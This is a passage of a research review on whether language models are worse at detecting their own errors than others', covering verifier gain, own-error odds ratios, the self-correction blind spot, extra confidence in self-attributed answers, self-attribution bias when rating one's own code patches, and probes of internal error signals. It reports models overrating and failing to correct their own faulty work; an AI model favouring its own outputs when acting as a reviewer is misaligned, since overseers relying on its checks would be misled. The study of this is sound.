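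Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after post-training, which included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Post-training raised solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. The trained models rejected fewer of their own right answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and they became substantially more useful as critics of other families' work. This evidence is more persuasive than a comparison between unrelated models because it follows the same models through a change that made them better solvers. But post-training also changes which mistakes a solver makes, so the critics were judging different errors before and after.

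### How much a critic adds

To measure how useful a critic is in practice, Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain. Suppose a solver keeps producing answers to a question until the critic accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the share of final answers that are right approaches the critic's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. Verifier gain is this precision minus the solver's accuracy without a critic. If the solver's accuracy is a, and the critic accepts a share t of right answers and a share m of wrong ones, then

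$$\text{gain} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,m} - a$$

For example, suppose a solver gets 50 answers right out of 100, and the critic accepts 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 accepted answers, 45 are right, so precision is 75%, a gain of 25 points over the solver's 50% accuracy. A critic that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

The formula assumes unlimited attempts, so Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 solver-critic pairs, with the solver allowed up to ten attempts per question. The measured improvements followed the predicted ones more closely with ten attempts than with three.

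Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from critics in other families. More accurate solvers didn't gain more from self-checking than less accurate ones did, partly because they have less room to improve. If the critic in the example keeps the same acceptance rates but the solver is right 90% of the time, precision rises to 96% and the gain falls to six points. A small gain from self-checking therefore doesn't show that a strong solver is bad at recognising its own errors. The miss rates are better evidence, because they don't depend directly on the solver's accuracy.

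Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check themselves while solving. They searched solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one of these phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The search is crude, since "wait" doesn't always introduce a real check. The four families also differ in many other ways.

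If this explanation is right, good self-checking could raise a model's miss rate. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes in 100 answers and can recognise 30 of them. If it doesn't check its work while solving, a later check will catch those 30, and its miss rate will be 25%. If it does check and corrects those 30, only the 10 it can't recognise will remain, and its miss rate on a later check will be 100%. The model is equally good at recognising its own mistakes in both cases.

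### Stronger solvers make errors that are harder to catch

Whether or not a model checks its work as it goes, the mistakes that a strong solver still makes may be unusually hard to notice. This is the main objection to reading the results as a trade-off, because it could explain them without any own-error effect. Suppose that every critic misses 30% of a weak solver's errors and 80% of a strong solver's, regardless of whose errors they are:

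| Critic | Misses among its own errors | Misses among the other model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker solver | 30% | 80% |
| Stronger solver | 80% | 30% |

Neither critic favours its own work, but the stronger solver misses more of its own errors than the weaker one does of its own, and fewer of the other model's errors. Both results match what Lu and colleagues found. With many models, the difference on other models' errors would be smaller, because the critics would mostly be judging the same solvers. It wouldn't disappear, because the cross-family average for a critic from a strong family always excludes that family's own hard errors.

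The objection has good support from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models (14 open ones and GPT-4o) judged one another's answers to questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. In mathematics, the critic Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Nearly all the critics showed the same pattern in all three subjects, so the gap can't be due only to a Qwen critic accepting more wrong answers from another Qwen model.

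The comparison used only problems that every solver had answered wrongly at least once, so harder problems don't explain why stronger solvers' errors were harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues also found no clear relationship between a problem's difficulty and how often critics caught wrong answers to it. Difficulty mainly affected false alarms, which were more common on hard problems.

One reason may be that stronger solvers leave fewer obvious clues to their mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to check wrong solutions for self-contradictions and basic mathematical mistakes, and these errors became rarer as solvers got stronger. For example, a strong solver might overlook a case early in a proof and then reach a wrong conclusion without contradicting itself.

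Even a critic from another company, GPT-4o, improved the strongest solvers only slightly and helped weak-to-medium solvers most. On a set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma-2-9B before GPT-4o filtered their answers, but only 2.5 points more accurate afterwards. So the small gains that strong solvers get from checking their own answers don't necessarily mean they are especially bad at spotting their own mistakes.

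In Zhou and colleagues' study, better solvers were generally also better critics. The study measured critique with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy rose strongly with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it barely rose. These scores combine answers from all 15 solvers, so a critic's own answers have little effect on its score.

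### Who finds whose errors hardest

The same explanation accounts for a result in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) that looks like an own-error effect. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent mathematics competition problems, most of which required proofs. People with mathematical training spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps from 200 of the solutions. They marked a step wrong if it was incorrect, lacked proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

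Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in GPT-5's or Claude Sonnet 4's, so Gemini's low catch rate on its own solutions doesn't by itself show that it is partly blind to its own mistakes. All three models found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. Claude was the weakest solver and the weakest critic, so among these models, too, a weak model caught its own errors relatively easily because they were easy to catch.

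Gemini could also be especially bad at catching its own errors. A test would be whether it falls further behind GPT-5 on Gemini's errors than on the other models' errors. GPT-5 was the best critic of the three by balanced accuracy, and it caught more errors in its own work than in Gemini's. That counts against the idea that the strongest critics are the worst at finding their own errors, though it is only one model.

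Pandit and colleagues tested 29 critics, and the weaker ones accepted nearly everything. Their overall scores imply that Gemini missed about 21% of incorrect steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56% and GPT-4.1 about 86%. Stronger critics were therefore much less likely to miss an error on this benchmark, where most of the work they checked came from other models. The benchmark is less vulnerable to faulty answer keys because people graded each step.

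An imperfect answer key could have contributed to Lu and colleagues' results. For most benchmarks, their program checked whether the solver's final answer exactly matched the key, so a right answer in an unexpected form would count as wrong. As before, this would distort the results for strong solvers most. For example, a critic might accept 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 5% of the labels were wrong, that critic would seem to miss about 63% of the errors of a solver with 95% accuracy, but only 37% of the errors of a solver with 70% accuracy. Sudoku and the logic puzzles don't have this matching problem, because Lu and colleagues checked those answers against the rules of each task.

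### What harder errors don't explain

Lu and colleagues found that larger critics in the DeepSeek family accepted more wrong answers from other models in the family than smaller critics did. This is difficult to explain only by stronger solvers making errors that are harder to catch. The largest model judged only smaller models and the smallest judged only larger ones, so by that explanation larger critics should have had the easier task and missed fewer errors. They may just have been more lenient, or they may have shared more of the other models' blind spots.

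Lu and colleagues also found that critics accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled the critics' own. They measured resemblance by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists. Another possible explanation is that strong models may write alike and make errors that are harder to catch.

A second measure of resemblance is less open to that objection. Lu and colleagues calculated the probability each critic assigned to each solver's text, then subtracted the solver's average across all critics. They did this to remove differences in how predictable the solvers' text was, but it should also remove most differences in how hard the solvers' errors were to catch. Critics still accepted more wrong answers when they assigned the solver's text a higher probability than other critics did. Differences between critics could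 explain some of this, since a critic that assigns high probabilities to everyone's text might also be more lenient. Still, the result suggests that models have trouble noticing errors in work similar to their own.

### Thirty errors from the strongest model

A smaller study makes a more direct claim that better solvers are worse at fixing their own mistakes. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls this the "accuracy-correction paradox". Li tested three older models on 500 of the more complicated problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. After collecting each model's wrong solutions, Li asked the model whether each solution was correct and, separately, asked it to check the solution and correct any errors. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

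| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Errors recognised | Errors corrected | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 57% (37–75) | 17% (6–35) | 20% (8–39) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 10% (6–16) | 29% (22–37) | 61% (53–69) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 168 | 82% (75–87) | 27% (20–34) | 68% (60–75) |

DeepSeek, the most accurate model, corrected the smallest share of its errors, but it made only 30 and corrected five. Three more corrections would have matched GPT-3.5's share. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference is weak evidence.

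The difference is much clearer after three rounds of checking and solving again. DeepSeek's success rate barely improved, while the rates for the other two more than doubled. This may be because DeepSeek's remaining mistakes were harder to fix. Li's explanation, the "error depth hypothesis", is that weaker models make many shallow mistakes, such as arithmetic slips, while stronger models make fewer but deeper ones, such as misunderstanding the problem. If so, the low correction rate doesn't show that DeepSeek is worse at assessing its own work.

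Li's support for the hypothesis is weak. GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its own errors as calculation mistakes, and DeepSeek classified 22% of its own that way, but a model that misunderstood a problem may also misunderstand what went wrong. DeepSeek's figures (44% misinterpretation, 33% faulty logic and 22% calculation) also can't cover all 30 of its errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%, though they would fit a sample of nine.

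Mistakes in the answer key would also affect DeepSeek's result more than GPT-3.5's. If the key were wrong on 1% of the 500 problems, about five of DeepSeek's 30 apparent errors would be correct answers, which it would be right not to change. The same five problems would make up about 3% of GPT-3.5's errors.

The results for recognising errors don't show a trade-off either. The least accurate model recognised the most errors, but the model that ranked in the middle for accuracy recognised by far the fewest. Li showed the models only their own wrong solutions in this test, so a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 82% could reflect real skill or a tendency to report an error when asked whether there is one. Li also asked the models to rate their confidence in each verdict as high, medium or low. Those ratings would have been useful here, but the paper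 doesn't report them.

### Six critics and the same wrong answers

Separating an own-error effect from the difficulty of the errors requires several critics to judge the same errors, including their own. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with six small vision-language models, which take images as well as text. On five medical-image datasets, the models answered questions such as which organ is abnormal or how many lesions are visible. When they checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average.

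Jin and colleagues then collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them, for 122,364 verdicts. Each critic worked in a fresh conversation and wasn't told which model had produced an answer. A language model had identified the wrong answers by comparing the models' answers with reference answers, and a human expert agreed with it on 98 of 100 sampled cases.

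To analyse the verdicts, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, a regression that can account for many sources of variation at once. In simplified notation, the probability p that critic v accepts a wrong answer from solver g follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_v + \beta_g + \gamma_d + \delta_v\,[v = g] + u_q + u_a + u_{qv}$$

The term α is the critic's general leniency, β is how convincing the solver's errors are, and γ is the effect of the dataset. The three u terms allow for differences between questions, between individual answers, and in how each critic handles each question. The term in square brackets is 1 when the critic is judging its own answer and 0 otherwise, so δ is the own-error effect. If strong solvers' errors were harder for every critic to spot but no critic favoured its own, β and the u terms would account for the difference and δ would be zero.

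δ was clearly above zero for all six critics. Jin and colleagues report it as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise when the wrong answer is the critic's own. The ratios ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. If a critic had a 60% chance of accepting another model's wrong answer, a ratio of 2.32 would raise that to 78% for a wrong answer of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 would raise it to 93%.

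The result is strong evidence that these models are more likely to miss their own errors than comparable errors from other models. But the effect may not be specific to errors, since a critic that favours all its own answers would also accept more of its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them right and half wrong. After adjustment for other differences, critics were more likely to accept an answer if it was their own, by an average of 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 points for right ones. The difference of 7.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 12.0.

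So more than half of the effect on wrong answers in this sample could come from a general preference for the critic's own answers. The rest is also uncertain, because if critics already accept most right answers, a preference has less room to raise that rate. Comparing odds reduces this problem. When odds are compared, none of the six critics favoured its own wrong answers significantly more than its own right ones after correction for multiple tests.

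The regression also doesn't show why a critic accepts its own errors. The critic could recognise something familiar in the wording, or it could misread the image in the same way again. Jin and colleagues had the models answer some of the questions again without seeing their first answers. Of 1,503 answers that were wrong the first time, only 8% became right, and 76% repeated the same error or were compatible with it. Repeated misreading is therefore a plausible explanation. Separating it from a response to authorship requires showing a critic identical errors attributed to different sources.

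The effect may differ in size on other tasks. In a smaller comparison, five vision-language models accepted wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 points more often than wrong answers about ordinary images. All six models in the main experiment are small, with about four to eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current critics.

### Does the effect grow with skill?

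Jin and colleagues didn't test whether better critics have a larger own-error effect, but their appendix contains enough figures for a rough comparison:

| Critic | Own-error odds ratio (95% interval) | Balanced accuracy as a critic | Accuracy as a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 52.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 53.2% | 37.2% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 52.7% | 46.0% |
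| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 56.9% | 43.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 58.8% | 34.1% |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 56.7% | 46.5% |

The three better critics have the three smallest own-error effects, which is the opposite of what a trade-off would produce. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and the odds ratio is −0.66. With six models, about one in 11 random orderings would give a correlation at least that negative, so the evidence is only suggestive.

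The comparison is also circular, because the balanced accuracy figures come from critics judging their own answers. A large own-error effect therefore lowers a critic's score, which alone could produce a negative correlation. A fairer measure of skill would use only other models' answers. The range of skill is also narrow, since the best critic scored less than nine points above guessing.

A model's accuracy as a solver has little relationship with the own-error effect. The appendix doesn't give each model's initial accuracy across all five datasets, so the last column shows accuracy after five rounds of feedback with MirageCheck, Jin and colleagues' more careful checking procedure. In MirageCheck, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, turns any disagreement between the two into a specific question about the image, and uses what it then observes to decide whether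 to keep the first answer. Average accuracy barely changed, from 41.2% to 41.3%, so these figures are probably a fair guide to the models' original abilities. The rank correlation between these accuracy figures and the odds ratios is −0.31.

With ordinary self-checking instead of MirageCheck, average accuracy fell to 38.6% over the five rounds. The own-error effect has a correlation of +0.14 with accuracy measured this way. Neither figure suggests that better solvers have a substantially larger own-error effect, but with only six models, a moderate relationship in either direction could easily go undetected.

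The ranking of the critics by own-error effect isn't very stable either. Lingshu has the smallest odds ratio in the full analysis, but it showed the second-largest preference for its own wrong answers in the balanced test with 1,200 answers. MedGemma has by far the largest odds ratio but came fifth in the balanced test. A convincing test would need many more critics with a wider range of skill, and a regression that lets the own-error effect vary with each critic's d′ on other models' work. It could also include confidence with little extra work, because Jin and colleagues already asked each critic for a confidence figure between 0 and 1, though they don't analyse these figures in the paper.

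## Does a model judge the same error differently when it is its own?

Many models correct an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own earlier text, and they state more confidence in an answer presented as theirs. This difference doesn't consistently grow or shrink as models get better at correcting errors, and training can remove most of it. Most of the evidence concerns the second version of the claim, about a model's own mistakes. One study also measured confidence, so it is also relevant to the first version.

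Jin and colleagues separated ownership from difficulty statistically by having six critics judge the same pool of wrong answers without knowing who wrote them. It is more direct to keep the critic and the error the same and change only whose error it appears to be. The error is equally hard to find in both versions, so difficulty can't explain a difference in the results. Mistakes in the answer key also matter less, because the same label applies to both versions.

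A researcher can present an error to a model as its own in several ways, which have different effects. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's (the model's own). The researcher can put someone else's wrong answer in the assistant's turn, put it in the user's turn with a note that the model wrote it, or have the model write the wrong answer itself.

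### Correcting a user's error but not one's own

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. In one version of the test, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the same wrong answer appears as the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In the simplest example, the wrong answer is that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected the error when it came from the user, but ended its turn without comment when the error was in its own reply.

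The "self-correction blind spot" compares how often the model reaches the right final answer in the two versions:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of own errors corrected}}{\text{share of users' errors corrected}}$$

If a model corrects eight out of ten errors when they are the user's and two when they are its own, its blind spot is 1 − 2/8, or 75%. A model that corrects four and one, respectively, also has a blind spot of 75%, although it corrects half as many errors in each case.

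The average blind spot was 64.5%. Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue, which cut the average blind spot by 89%. The table shows the share of errors corrected, averaged over the 14 models:

| Questions | User's error | Own error | Own error followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions with a wrong answer | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics with an inserted mistake | 88% | 18% | 80% |
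| Harder mathematics with a language model's real mistake | 62% | 20% | 50% |

So the models could usually correct the errors, but often didn't start looking for them. That isn't quite the same as accepting a wrong answer, because in the second version nobody asks the model to judge the answer and it can just stop, whereas in the first it has to reply to the user. The test also didn't measure confidence, so it can't show that a model was sure of the wrong answers it left alone.

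The model also hadn't made the errors that this test presented as its own. Tsui separately collected mistakes that three small models had made and presented them as a user's. The models reached the right answer in only 4–11% of cases, and some of those successes could be luck on a second attempt. So most real mistakes were too hard for these models to correct, whoever seemed to have made them. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5% as a result of the controlled design, not as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in normal use.

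### Is the blind spot larger in better models?

Tsui reports a blind spot across model families and sizes. The published figures for the harder mathematics problems make it possible to check whether it varies with size or skill. Here are seven of the 14 models:

| Model | Users' errors corrected | Own errors corrected | Blind spot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 48% | 39% | 30 points |
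| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 25% | 32% | 11 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 15% | 75% | 46 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 14% | 76% | 44 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 8% | 89% | 67 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 25% | 64% | 45 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 2% | 89% | 16 points |

The blind spot averages 49% for the six models with at least 70 billion parameters and 83% for the eight smaller ones, the opposite of what we would expect from a trade-off. But the blind spot doesn't shrink with size in every model family. Qwen2.5 has almost the same blind spot at 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Qwen3 has a larger one at 32 billion than at 14 billion.

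Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between success with users' errors and the blind spot is −0.16. Replacing the blind spot with the simple difference between the two success rates changes the correlation to +0.43, which looks like a trade-off. Part of that correlation comes from how the difference is calculated, because a model that corrects only 18% of users' errors can't have a difference larger than 18 points. With 14 models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

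Success with users' errors is also an imperfect measure of critique skill. The test includes no correct solutions, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and a model can succeed by ignoring the flawed solution and solving the problem from scratch. Llama-3.3-70B corrected only 36% of users' errors, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B corrected 66%. But Llama corrected 46% of its own errors after "Wait", so its blind spot is probably larger than the 32% in the table.

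Two Claude models show how much the answer can depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller average blind spot than the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku (41% against 52.5%), and a much smaller one on the harder mathematics (34% against 79%). But Sonnet 4 had the larger blind spot on the trivial questions, where it corrected nearly all of the users' errors and only 43% of its own. Haiku corrected 82% of the users' errors and 69% of its own on those questions.

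### Training can remove most of the difference

Models trained to reason before answering had small blind spots, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than users' errors. Averaged over the three sets of questions, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of its own errors with its reasoning mode off and 89% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the rate to 79%.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction-following datasets Tsui examined, the median example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" or "however". In two large reasoning datasets, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example.

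To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, over 98% of them from outside mathematics. The share of its own errors that it corrected rose from 6% to 40%, averaged over the three sets, while the share of users' errors that it corrected fell slightly, from 54% to 51%. This makes it hard to argue that a model that is good at correcting errors must be blind to its own.

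### The same answer gets more confidence as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the same approach to measure confidence, presenting an answer either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message and then asking how likely it was to be correct. On the multiple-choice exam described earlier, confidence averaged 16 percentage points higher for answers presented as the model's own when measured with P(True), 18 points higher with written percentages and 27 points higher with phrases. Some wrong answers received almost no confidence when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's.

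Confidence also rose for right answers, so the effect isn't limited to errors. Calibration was worse for the model's own answers, but the study doesn't report whether confidence sensitivity also fell.

The study compared a small and a large model from each of three families. The table gives the extra confidence in the model's own answers, in percentage points, with the small model first:

| Family | P(True) | Written percentages | Phrases |
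|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | 13 → 11 | 8 → 2 | 24 → 3 |
| Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) | 16 → 7 | 20 → 35 | 42 → 46 |
| Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion) | 31 → 16 | 12 → 32 | 27 → 20 |

The larger model in every family shows less bias with P(True), but in two of the three families it shows much more with written percentages. Researchers who used only one of these methods could have concluded that ownership bias shrinks with size, or that it usually grows, depending on which they chose. GPT-5.2 showed a bias of 8, 11 and 22 points with the three methods, so the effect isn't limited to small open models.

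Some extra confidence in one's own answers can be reasonable. Suppose a critic notices a feature that is four times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. If the answer came from a user who is right half the time, the chance that it is correct is 20%. If it came from the critic, and the critic is right 90% of the time, the chance is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 4} \approx 69\%$$

If a solver is right 60% of the time, its answer would have only a 27% chance of being correct after the same warning sign. A perfectly calibrated strong solver would therefore be more confident in its wrong answers than a weak one, given the same warning sign. This can also produce an apparent trade-off between finding errors and knowing one's own mistakes, even if the model's self-knowledge is good.

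It could explain part of the result on the multiple-choice exam, where the researchers presented each of the four options as the model's answer. The model had good reason to trust answers it had chosen, but it hadn't chosen most of these. However, calibration was also worse for the model's own answers on school mathematics and on a version of the exam without options. In both of those tests, the models judged answers they had generated, and much of the extra confidence was unjustified.

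Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think the bias arises because the models implicitly trust whatever they have generated. They argue that it isn't sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, because sycophancy would raise confidence in the user's answers instead. But the two versions of the prompt differed slightly in wording as well as in the marked author, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

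### Reviewing one's own code

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software projects and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They compared the ratings with the projects' test results. When a patch appeared in a user's turn in a fresh conversation, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response that produced it.

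Here AUROC measures critique skill, meaning how well the ratings separate working patches from faulty ones. It fell because the models raised their ratings of faulty patches more than those of working ones. This is closer to an own-error effect than the general rise in confidence on the exam was. An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for judging code by reading it, so the patches may have been unusually easy to tell apart. The effect could differ on subtler faults.

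The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch itself. When the researchers put another model's patch in the assistant's turn, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a critic only on prewritten examples could therefore overestimate how well it will review its own work.

A fresh conversation is an obvious remedy, but the evidence that it improves ordinary reviews is weaker. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model reviewed them once in the original session, twice in that session, or once in a new session containing only the finished work. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the first two figures in each row of the table:

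| Review | Reported errors that were real | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session worked clearly better than a second review in the original session, but its small lead over a single review in the original session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). That lead came from fewer false alarms, since the review in the new session found slightly fewer of the planted errors.

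An earlier version of the paper claimed a wider advantage. Song withdrew the claim after excluding one of the three runs of single reviews, because its records could not be confirmed as unedited model output. With that run included, the advantage would have been statistically significant. The remaining comparison also can't separate the effect of the session from the effect of language, because the model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the new one. Matching English reports against a Korean answer key may have lowered the new session's score.

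### Telling the model who wrote it

A model's rating of a piece of work seems to depend much less on who is named as its author than on where it appears in the conversation. When Khullar and colleagues kept the patches in a user's turn and changed only the stated author, average ratings typically varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. In a similar test described in *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents graded 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned author labels and showed no meaningful sign of favouring code attributed to their own company's model.

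Anthropic has tested its own models for this kind of favouritism by measuring whether they rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had written them. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the bias was under 0.2 points out of ten for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, larger for Sonnet 4.6, and largest for Haiku 4.5.

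Among these four models, the more capable ones showed less favouritism. But the models were simply told who had written a transcript, a cue that has little effect in the other studies too. The test also measured favouritism towards transcripts in general. A model could therefore show no favouritism on this test and still overrate a faulty patch it had just written.

### Poor self-knowledge or a conversational habit?

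One reading of these results is that models have poor self-knowledge, in the sense that they treat their own work as more reliable than it is. Another is that they have learned a habit from conversations in which an assistant rarely contradicts itself partway through a reply. A model with this habit would continue from its own text without necessarily overestimating it. The two readings predict different results:

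| Change to the test | Poor self-knowledge predicts | Conversational habit predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Wait" after the model's own error | Little improvement | Large improvement | Large improvement |
| Say that the model wrote a patch, but leave it in the user's turn | Higher ratings | Little change | Little change |
| Ask directly how likely the model's own answer is to be correct | Bias remains | Bias mostly disappears | Bias remains |
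| Put another model's patch in the assistant's turn and ask for a rating | Little change if the model can tell it isn't its own | Higher ratings | Little change |

The habit explains Tsui's results well, because the model had to interrupt itself without being asked, and one word or a modest amount of training was often enough to make it do so. It explains the code ratings less well, because those models were asked for an explicit assessment and their bias depended on who had really written the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated how risky code was in a related test, more room to reason didn't consistently reduce its bias, so the reasoning that helps a model interrupt its own mistakes may not make its ratings impartial.

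Researchers also disagree about why "Wait" works. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) argues that the marked role matters and "Wait" is incidental. On this account, a model can still revise the content of its own reasoning but can't single it out to criticise. Tsui's experiments on two small models suggest two separate mechanisms. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 2% of its own school mathematics errors, and 26% after Tsui changed the internal activity that distinguishes the model's text from the user's. Adding "Wait" also helped a lot, but hardly changed that activity.

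Neither explanation implies that better critics should be worse at seeing their own errors. If the main cause is a model's habit of continuing its own text, the effect should depend mostly on how developers train the model and where its work appears in the conversation. If models overrate their own work, skill could matter, but a fair test would have to account for stronger solvers having better reasons to trust their answers. The habit of continuing one's own text also can't explain the own-error effect that Jin and colleagues found, because their critics worked in fresh conversations.

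## What could make critique skill and self-knowledge come apart?

Critique skill and self-knowledge can change independently because a model's verdicts and confidence figures are separate outputs, even when they draw on some of the same information inside the model. Several interventions improve a model's confidence estimates without changing its answers or verdicts. Fine-tuning has also changed how accurate critics are without making them consistently better calibrated. Two mechanisms could produce a trade-off. Rewards for right answers can raise accuracy while making token probabilities useless as a measure of confidence, and a better model may repeat a larger share of its remaining mistakes every time. But neither mechanism shows that learning to find errors itself damages self-knowledge, and most of the evidence concerns models answering questions.

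### A second assessment of the same answer

Neuroscientists distinguish first-order from second-order confidence. In a first-order system, a single signal both selects the answer and sets the confidence. A language model works this way if it always gives its most probable answer and uses that answer's probability as its confidence. Its confidence may be low, but it can't rate another answer as more likely. In a second-order system, a partly separate process assesses the finished answer and can reject it, as when someone can't recall a name but recognises that their guess is wrong.

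A purely first-order critic, which rejects an answer only when it differs from the answer it would give, would have an extreme own-error effect. It could be very good at finding other models' mistakes but would never detect its own, because it would have no reason to reject its own answer.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models have a second signal. Gemma 3 27B gave its most probable answer to each of 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed Gemma each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second one. When judging its own answers, Gemma had a d′ of 1.67 but a strong bias towards accepting them. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. With the same d′ and no bias, it would have missed only about 20% of its errors, but it would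 also have rejected about 20% of its right answers.

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own, with a d′ of 2.57 for plausible supplied answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones. A model's own errors are the wrong answers most plausible to it, so they should be harder for it to reject even if there is no separate own-error effect.

If Gemma were purely first-order, the token probabilities of its answers should predict its verdicts about as well as its stated confidence does. But among its wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones it would accept with an AUROC of 74%, while token probabilities did no better than chance (48%). So Gemma's stated confidence reflects some assessment of the answer that the token probabilities don't contain.

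Kumaran and different co-authors had earlier found that models store such an assessment at the line break immediately after the answer, and that this signal drives their stated confidence. The newer study trained a probe on the activity at that line break, which comes before any request to check the answer. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probe predicted the model's verdicts with an AUROC of 96%, compared with 72% for the best combination of outward signals.

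But the probe predicts what Gemma will decide, not whether the decision is right. Its success means that when Gemma missed one of its own errors, its internal activity usually already indicated that it would judge the answer correct. So most of these misses don't look like cases where Gemma detected an error but failed to report it.

The second answers give better evidence of unreported information. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new ones were right. Two outward signals, its stated confidence and the strength of its verdict, barely predicted which new answers were right (AUROCs of 52% and 53%), but the probe reached 61%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 77%, compared with 57% for the outward signals.

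Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the stored signal causes the verdicts. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the model's representation of each answer with an average, which cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original activity only at the line break, in the 30th of Gemma's 62 layers, and d′ rose to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. The line break therefore carries enough information for the model to detect many of its errors.

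Removing the activity at the line break alone had almost no effect, because the last word of the answer carries much of the same information. At one middle layer, removing the activity at the last word left d′ at 0.82, and removing the activity at both positions left it at 0.31. A probe could predict the verdict from the activity at some later positions, but restoring that activity didn't help the model at all. Finding information with a probe therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it.

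These results count against a built-in trade-off in how models judge their own answers. Confidence and verdict depend partly on the same signal, so improving the signal should improve both. Their accuracy could still diverge if training changed how the model turns the signal into a verdict but not how it turns the signal into a confidence score. The study covers two models and doesn't compare weaker critics with stronger ones.

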